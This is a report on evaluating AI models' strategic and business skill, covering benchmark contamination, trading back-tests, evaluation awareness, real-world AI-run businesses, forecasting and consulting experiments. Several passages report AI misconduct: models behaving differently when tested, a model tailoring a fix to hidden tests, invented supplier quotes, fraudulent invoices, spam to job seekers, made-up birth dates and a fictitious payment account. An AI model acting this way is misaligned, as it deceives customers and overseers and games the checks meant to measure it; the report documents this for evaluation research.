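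A test can also resemble material the model was trained on. EnterpriseBench's interviews come from preparation books, whose cases tend to follow familiar patterns. A model trained on many of them may ask the right questions without having seen the particular case. That skill helps when a client's problem follows the same pattern but is of little use otherwise.

Training a model on one set of data can make it less accurate on other data. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. Its accuracy on data from that period rose from 52% to 72%, but its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

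### Back-tests and remembered prices

A back-test runs a trading strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. If the model recalls those prices, it can seem to predict them.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured the effect of recall with multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. They excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating last month's value. They told GPT-5, a model from 2025, to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. It chose correctly 83% of the time for the period it knew about, but only 39% for later dates. Guessing would give about 27%, so most of GPT-5's lead over guessing disappeared when it could not remember the outcome.

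Telling GPT-5 to ignore anything after a given date cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but barely changed its accuracy. Asking the model what it knew was also unreliable. For the period it knew about, GPT-5 correctly gave 75% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct value, $55.51.

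A language model that has memorized past prices can make large profits in simulated trading. Li and colleagues tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o on market data from 2021 and from late 2024, after the model's training data ended. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period.

Such a fall may not be due entirely to memory. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) made a similar comparison with five large technology shares and included simple trading rules that have no memory. The table shows each return minus the return from buying and holding the five shares, in percentage points.

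| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Following moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Results for rules with no knowledge of the future changed by up to 11 points in either direction. Memory is a likely reason for the models' larger falls, but the comparison cannot show how much of each fall it explains. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring how well a model recalls each past outcome. It finds that forecasts are more strongly related to results where recall is better, and that this link disappears for outcomes after the model's training cutoff. The study attributes a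 considerable share, but not all, of the apparent forecasting skill to memory.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to subtract the memory. Before a model chooses a word, it gives each candidate a score. The researchers obtain these scores twice, once with the financial data and once from memory alone, and combine them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

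The number α is larger when the model seems to have memorised a particular share on a particular date. Suppose "buy" and "sell" score 2 and 1 with the data, and 3 and 0 from memory alone. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the preference for buying disappears.

Across five small models, the correction for memory cut a model's average return for 2010–2020 by up to 67.1%. It hardly changed the 2025 returns of the three larger ones, which suggests that it mostly removed memory and left their skill intact. Among eleven models, the ranking for 2010–2020 already had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking for 2025, and the correction raised this to 0.85. Memory therefore seems to have distorted the size of the returns more than the ranking of the models.

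Using only dates after the model's training avoids hindsight, as long as the model cannot search the web, but it leaves little data. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 5% a year, and this excess return has a standard deviation of 10%. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, the test needs:

years = (2 × 10 / 5)² = 16

A six-month test is far too short to tell such a strategy from luck. Business strategies can take even longer to assess. Chen et al. (2025), whose *VCBench* tests predictions of which start-up founders will succeed, note that success takes 8 to 12 years to judge.

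Researchers can sometimes use test questions from before a model's stated cutoff if they measure where its knowledge ends. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its answers to their questions were no better than guessing from mid-2021 onward. Its knowledge of other subjects may extend later, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement in each field.

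### Disguised, private and newly made questions

Researchers who cannot wait for new outcomes can disguise old ones, as Allen and McDonald did by renaming the two battery technologies. *VCBench* anonymizes founders' profiles, though a model may still identify a founder by combining details.

Changing a problem's names or story doesn't change its solution, so a model that recognises the problem can still use a solution it remembers. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game about the numbers 1 to 9, in which three numbers that add up to 15 correspond to a winning line. Models often adapted, which suggests that they did not rely only on remembered board positions. But they often seemed to work out which game it was, and could then have used a remembered strategy.

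A stronger check changes the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so accepting any offer earns the responder more points than rejecting it, although people often turn down low offers. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. A responder who wants the most points should now reject an offer of 37 and accept one of 45.

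Only one of twelve open models set its limit at the level the new payoffs required, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two others moved their limits part of the way there, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the leading models may do better.

*Profit Mirage* applies the same idea to trading by changing the prices, news and company figures that an agent sees. One agent still made the same prediction 82% of the time. This suggests that it relied on recall, but some of the changes may have been too small to justify a different prediction. An altered test needs a known correct answer for each version, and share-price prediction lacks one, unlike the ultimatum game.

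Keeping test questions private makes them harder for models to memorise. Scale AI's programming test SWE-bench Pro has public and private tasks. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, according to Morph, an AI vendor. The private tasks come from commercial software and may be harder, so the ten-point gap does not measure contamination. Keeping questions private also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Licences prevent Patel and colleagues from publishing their cases, so anyone checking their work has to obtain the cases and rebuild the benchmark.

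Researchers can also generate new tasks, as *GENSTRAT* did with card games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared well-known positions with ones made by placing pieces at random. With little or no time to think, Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 2.2% of the well-known positions and 72.0% of the random ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 0.2% and 51.6%.

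The rules of chess are the same in every position, so this is good evidence that the models had not fully learned them. It is weaker evidence about strategy, because random positions are harder as well as less familiar, and no people took the same test. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, and 14.4% of Claude's answers across all positions were in the wrong format. However, they found the same pattern with a different notation for the moves.

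### How the set-up changes the score

Some changes to a test add no information, so a model that responds to them is making an error. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Such large swings were uncommon. Presenting the same information differently changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or conditions did so in 56 of 111. Reordering the actions does not reveal every bias. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models favoured an action labelled A wherever it appeared in the list.

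The effect of the story around a game is harder to judge. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which models played the prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs but different stories. GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was about a business meeting, but it cooperated 98.7% of the time when the players were friends seeking a compromise. If only the payoffs matter, cooperating with the friend was a mistake. But a reader could reasonably take "compromise" as the goal, in which case the test is at fault for being unclear. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate changed less, from 9% to 32%, but this was mostly because it rarely cooperated in either story, so its steadier behaviour is not a sign of better strategy.

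A deadline changes the problem a model has to solve. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Both models played 12 games against rivals, so Claude's record must be six wins out of six without a deadline and two out of six with one. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from those without in other ways, such as what was at stake. The results give some reason to test a model both with and without time pressure, but there were too few games to show which model handles it better.

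Extra information can help with one task and hurt another. In *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 50 business scenarios, first as text alone and then with charts drawn from the same company data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the charts raised the average score for forecasting risks by 0.24 but lowered the score for dividing a budget by 0.08, and all nine models did worse at the budget task. Each kind of chart helped with the budget on its own, so the models seem to have had trouble combining them. This is a real weakness in the models, because managers have to combine charts all the time. The low text-only scores for forecasting risks are partly due to the test, because the charts revealed trends that the text did not spell out.

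Thinking time can matter more than any of these changes. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 think for longer, its chess moves weakened its position by 72% less on average. It still played much worse in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones, even though it used about five times as many tokens on them.

Better tools and software can also raise a score. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that models did significantly better on this programming test after Epoch AI upgraded the harness, the test environments and the token limits in February 2026. But more elaborate software does not always help, as the *CEO-Bench* reruns in Claude Code and Codex showed. A firm should count a poor score against a model only if the test gave the model tools at least as good as the firm would provide, and at least as much thinking time.

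### Recognising a test and aiming at the score

Testers usually assume that a model will behave in real use as it does in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This does not show that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently because of it do not always go together.

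If a model recognises that it is being tested, its strategic score could rise or fall. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model that treats NovaMind's million dollars as play money might take risks that it would avoid with a real company's savings. Claude Opus 5's invented quotes in Vending-Bench Arena might likewise overstate how often it would lie to a real supplier. A good record in a simulation would also be weak reassurance, because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested.

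Models can also score well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source software to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. The tests are therefore less strict than the maintainers, but the review does not show that the models tailored their fixes to the tests.

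OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose automatic tests required a setting that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2 met this requirement by recalling the setting from the software's later release notes, and wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

If the rubric for a strategy test gives credit for each relevant risk and takes nothing off for irrelevant ones, a model can score well by listing every risk it can think of. A baker given a list of thirty risks would still have to work out which two could put the shop out of business.

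### Selective reporting and worn-out tests

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the LMArena leaderboard let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the best score. Under the standard Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of direct comparisons instead of half. *GENSTRAT* and Allen and McDonald also used LMArena ratings to measure general ability, so selective reporting could have affected their comparisons.

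Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public projects, and AI companies used it widely from 2024 to compare their models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and finding serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions because a function had a different name. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

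The models' training data had also included some of the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Above a certain point, higher scores could therefore reflect better recall more than better programming. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Strategy tests based on published cases or popular teaching simulations could become unreliable in the same way, and this would be harder to detect because strategic problems rarely have an exact solution to look for in a model's answers.

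### What a published score should state

Epoch AI's page is a good example of how to report results, even though the benchmark is no longer useful. It gives the prompt, tools, token limits and version history, and explains why Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI's test harness blocks network access and removes later changes to each project so that the model cannot look up the solution.

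Before anyone compares two scores on strategy, each should come with the following facts:

- the exact version of the model and of the benchmark, and the date of the test
- when the questions and outcomes became public, and how far the model's knowledge of the subject extends when measured
- the full instructions, including the goal and any deadline
- the harness, tools and memory, and the limits on thinking and time
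- the number of runs, how the score combines them, and any runs or tasks left out
- how many models, prompts or settings the team tried before it chose what to publish
- who or what graded the answers, and how a simple baseline scored under the same conditions

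## Whether results hold when models act in real markets or predict real events

Real markets and future events avoid some of the faults that designed tests have even when their scores are fully documented. A model cannot have memorised what customers will do next month. No grader has to decide whether a plan sounds good, because people either buy or they don't. Customers can also do things that no programmer anticipated, such as persuading a shopkeeper to give away stock.

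Testing models on real outcomes also has drawbacks. If the baker's second shop fails in a winter of roadworks, the failure is weak evidence that signing the lease was a mistake, because nobody can rerun that winter without the roadworks. Opening shops in twenty streets would average out the luck, but it would take twenty leases. The law also requires a person or a company to sign each lease, and any cheating by the model in a real trial would affect real people. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* notes that a model may detect that it is in a simulation, but that nobody can reproduce a real deployment.

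### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a model has to think of a business as well as run it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Each had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that people could not get by asking a chatbot.

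How much people helped is less clear. Faisal reports that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra requested it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person.

All 15 businesses had lost money by the first report on 5 December.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Average spending (revenue plus loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
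| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 | $282 |

A business that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all 15. The five businesses with the smallest losses sold nothing, and four of them were Astra's. According to Andon Labs, Astra concluded that doing nothing would pay best. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), reports that the lab attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Ranking businesses by profit over three days favors such pessimism whether or not it is justified.

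Fable's results are more informative because it found customers. It brought in $338 from same-day funeral programmes and $316 from energy reports that builders need for permits. But the funeral business lost $503, more than any other business, so it must have spent about $840. All the sales in the trial came through Google's advertising system, where Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, with the same spending and average order, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly less than the roughly $1,710 it spent.

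Five businesses per model are too few to rank Fable against Astra. Their average losses differ by $113, with a standard error of about $88, and half of Fable's total loss came from the funeral business. If losses keep varying this much, Andon Labs would need about 24 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. Astra's lead over Neon is less likely to be due to chance, at $167 with a standard error of $54.

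The trial was also too short to show whether any of these businesses could be profitable. Few new businesses make a profit in their first few days, and Fable 5's best run in *CEO-Bench* still showed a heavy loss after 30 days. Advertising can pay for itself later if customers come back, though funeral programmes probably bring few repeat customers.

Reported losses leave out the cost of running the models, which may exceed all other costs. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing and spent $360 on purchases. Computing cost about $2,800 more, or roughly $400 per model, which exceeded the money each started with.

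That trial also shows why real-world tests need strict rules. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Faisal reports milder misconduct in Andon Labs' trial, where Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

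Andon Labs concludes that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own. Its claim that they are getting close is generous, since Fable earned back 41 cents of each dollar it spent and Neon earned back nine cents.

### From losses to profit in an office shop

The longest record of a model running a real business comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began as a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad. For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling the model, also acted as its wholesaler.

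The shop lost money. When it was offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, the model announced the end of discount codes but brought them back within days. At one point it promised to deliver products in person, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

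*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. New software showed the model what each item had cost and let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

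By December 2025, weekly losses had largely stopped. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The customers, who were employees, had also grown tired of pressing for deals.

Serious errors remained. An employee stopped the two agents from signing a contract to fix the price of onions for January, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who had their own machine, manipulated the model into giving away its entire stock.

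In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that, after a year, humans probably could not do much better than the AI managing the office vending machine. He may be right, but his firm runs the machine, and he gave no results from people managing the same one.

### A shop and a café with rent to pay

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and staff. Blooloop reports that it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent named Luna, which chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and interviewed and hired the employees. Luna runs on Claude models. In August it dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For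 First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The second business is a café in Stockholm, which lost $6,000 under a Gemini model before Andon Labs switched to a GPT model. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026), published in mid-May, presented the café's first two weeks as a success. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. An AI-run café probably draws curious visitors at first, so its opening weeks are a poor guide to its normal trade.

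The shop was losing money too. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account from September, gives high rent and wages as reasons for the losses at both sites. Andon Labs still expects both to become profitable as models improve. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether a human manager would also have lost money at these sites.

### What the simulations predicted

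Success in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, was an early sign of success in a real one. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in the original version of the benchmark. By the end of that year, leading models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

The simulation has been a much poorer guide to other kinds of business. GPT-6 Astra came first on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of September 2026, turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came first among the real businesses, but it did so by spending the least and selling nothing. The matching ranks are therefore not evidence that the simulation predicts how models perform in real businesses.

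GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best *CEO-Bench* run and averaged $9,619 in the simulated vending business. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it had 24 hours to grow a working phone app that had 61 users. It gained five users and no revenue, and spent much of the day looking for a way to reach more people. One day is a far shorter test than a simulated year, but the failure resembles those in Andon Labs' trial, where most of the businesses never found a customer. A simulated vending machine has customers from the start, so a model can score well without being able to find any.

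The simulations predicted some types of error better than others. In an early simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became convinced that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. The model running the office shop was similarly deluded when it believed it could wear a blazer. Vending-Bench 2 adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds, as Epoch AI notes, but most of the trouble in the office shop came from customers asking for favours. Claude Opus 5 paid almost no refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, whereas the office shopkeeper gave too many. The models were different, and the office customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, so it is hard to know whether a model running an ordinary shop would withhold refunds or give too many.

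### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tests also use real events, but they are much cheaper and can cover thousands of questions. The model gives a probability for something that has not happened yet, which rules out contamination. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

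Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions for the baker:

| Event | Happened? | Forecaster A | Squared error | Forecaster B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket starts baking by June | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Flour price rises by more than 10% | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
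| Roadworks end by March | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | | 0.097 | | 0.218 |

B was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring punishes a confident mistake heavily.

The rule also rewards honesty. If the true probability is *t* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is:

*t*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *t*)*q*² = (*q* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

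The first term on the right is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and is largest for events whose true probability is near 50%. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore comparable only after adjusting for difficulty.

### Models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases of share prices, economic figures and similar data. The superforecasters were clearly ahead in 2024 and still led in late 2025, by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

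The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. This happened a few months earlier than expected. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

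The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so they answered different questions from the new systems. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that both models and people see the market's price when they answer a market question, so they could do well by copying it. ForecastBench reports results on a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. In August 2026, Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, while repeating the market's price would have scored 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without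 it, barely better than always answering 50%.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they could see. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without that correction, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the price. Omitting the correction is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. So the best system probably adds something to the market price, but most entries would have done better by copying the price.

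Professional forecasters still outperformed bots in a 2026 comparison on Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs bot tournaments. The bots came close to the combined forecast of the platform's users. Across the two sets of results, the best systems performed at or just below the level of the best people.

Most of the evidence concerns the near future. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment points out that the questions with known answers lean towards the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the point is correct and important for strategy. A model that predicts next month's flour price well may not be good at predicting conditions in the last years of a ten-year lease.

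### Predicting which start-ups succeed

Tests on start-ups involve predictions much further ahead, and they include the real outcomes that were missing from the studies in which graders rated business plans. *VCBench*, from 2025, contains 9,000 profiles of founders whose results are already known. To stop models from recognising the founders, its designers removed names and replaced revealing details with broader ones, such as a university's ranking instead of its name. In their tests, this cut the risk of identification by more than 90%.

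*VCBench* tests whether models can predict which founders will succeed. Only about 1.9% of founders in the wider market meet its standard of success, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about 98% of the time there. Accuracy is therefore uninformative, and the benchmark emphasises precision, the share of a model's picks that succeed. DeepSeek-V3, since replaced, achieved more than six times the precision of random picks, and most of the nine models tested improved on random selection by more than the human investors in the comparison did.

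Precision depends on the base rate, however, and the designers included more successes than the market has, about 9%. Suppose a model picks 20% of the founders who will succeed and 2% of those who will fail. Then:

precision = 0.20 × base rate / (0.20 × base rate + 0.02 × (1 − base rate))

About half of this model's picks would succeed in the benchmark, but only about 16% would in the market. That rate could still be excellent for a fund that backs fifty companies and needs a few large winners, but it is too low for someone putting their savings into one company.

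A founder's profile also describes a career and an education, not a plan, so a model could pick good founders without being able to tell a good strategy from a bad one.

### From a forecast to a plan

The introduction to the *Strategy Science* special issue lists forecasting as the first of its four levels of strategic reasoning. Every commitment under uncertainty depends on an estimate of what will happen, so a model that forecasts badly will plan badly. But most forecasting questions are about events the forecaster does not influence, whereas a strategist has to predict how each possible action would change the outcome.

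Suppose the baker's second shop would gain $100,000 if the supermarket stays out of baking and lose $60,000 if it starts. A well-calibrated model estimates a 40% chance that the supermarket will start baking. The expected gain is then 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = $36,000, so the baker signs the lease. But the 40% estimate may be accurate only if the baker doesn't open the second shop. If a busy new shop would show the supermarket that bread is profitable and raise the chance to 70%, the baker should expect to lose $12,000.

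A forecasting test, like a written case, gives the model the question, so it does not test whether the model would have asked a better one or could have carried out a plan. Astra's pessimism about its five businesses was correct for the first 77 hours, but that did not help it find a business worth running.

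## Whether model advice improves decisions that people make

A manager usually asks a model for advice and then decides, since few owners would let a model run a shop alone, as Andon Labs did. A benchmark score measures only the advice, but the decision also depends on what the manager asks, which answers they believe, and which they act on.

A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose the baker asks two models the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to open on Sundays or drop a slow-selling loaf. Model A makes crude mistakes, such as recommending a price below the cost of the flour, and the baker catches most of them. Model B makes fewer mistakes but supports them with plausible figures, and the baker catches only one.

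| | Good advice | Mistakes the baker catches | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 95 |
| Model B | 90 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 91 |

The table assumes that the baker never rejects good advice. More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of wrong advice that the user catches, and *f* the share of right advice that the user rejects by mistake. For yes-or-no questions:

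share of right decisions = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Model B matches model A only if the baker catches half of model B's mistakes. If the baker would have made 93 right decisions without help, model A's advice raises that number and model B's lowers it. A benchmark can estimate *p*, but measuring *c* and *f* requires an experiment with people.

### Consultants who used GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts. The consultants had a reason to try hard, because the firm named the top performers to supervisors and denied the bottom 5% a form of recognition that counted towards bonuses.

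About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. GPT-4 users finished 12.2% more steps and worked about 25% faster. Human graders gave their answers an average of 5.7 out of 10, or 5.9 if they had taken the course, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. That gain of 30% to 34% fell to 12% to 14% when design students rated only how creative each shoe idea was. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most.

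The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed and tested the case with the firm so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

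| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average rating of the write-up, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Overall, GPT-4 users were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than people working without it. BCG reports the same result as 23% worse performance because it divides the drop by the 84.5% of people without GPT-4 who chose correctly.

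The raters did not know the right answer and judged only how clear, coherent and persuasive the reasoning in the write-ups was. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3. Those written with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier ratings. That puts them at about 7, a point above the average for right recommendations written without AI. Only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a chief executive who received a wrong memo written with GPT-4 and a right one written without AI could easily have preferred the wrong one.

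Consultants who took the course did worse than those who had GPT-4 without it, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. They also finished soonest. They may have checked less, but their times alone can't prove this because GPT-4 also speeds up writing.

BCG found that people did best on the creative task when they did not try to improve GPT-4's output, but on the brand case they went wrong by accepting it. The designers had made the two kinds of task similarly complex, so consultants had little to indicate when they should not trust GPT-4.

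The 19-point drop comes from a single case that the designers built to mislead the model, so it does not estimate the usual harm from using one. The result is also dated, since the journal version adds new graders but no newer model. A current model might well notice the details in the interviews, and then the same consultants would benefit from trusting it. Repeating the experiment today would require a case that misleads a current model. Such cases probably still exist, because even the stronger models in AA-Briefcase did worse in June 2026 when they had to combine many files.

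### Better proposals, but less skill in choosing among them

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment run at Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The April 2025 working paper covers 776 professionals, and the journal version covers 791. Each spent a one-day online workshop working on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as developing a new product or new packaging. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

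Experts in business and technology rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer used AI. The table shows ratings relative to those for people who worked alone without AI.

| | Difference in rated quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.37 means that a typical proposal written by an individual with AI was rated higher than about 64% of those written by individuals without it. Pairs with AI also scored higher than pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

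The experts rated written proposals, not products that customers had bought. People who worked alone with AI wrote about 886 words on average, compared with 381 for people without it. The extra length may account for some of the higher ratings.

In the workshop, each person or pair also wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Choosing at random would pick the best idea 20% of the time. Pairs without AI picked the best one about 50% of the time, and people and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Given the number of proposals, the standard error of that 13-point gap is about 5.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

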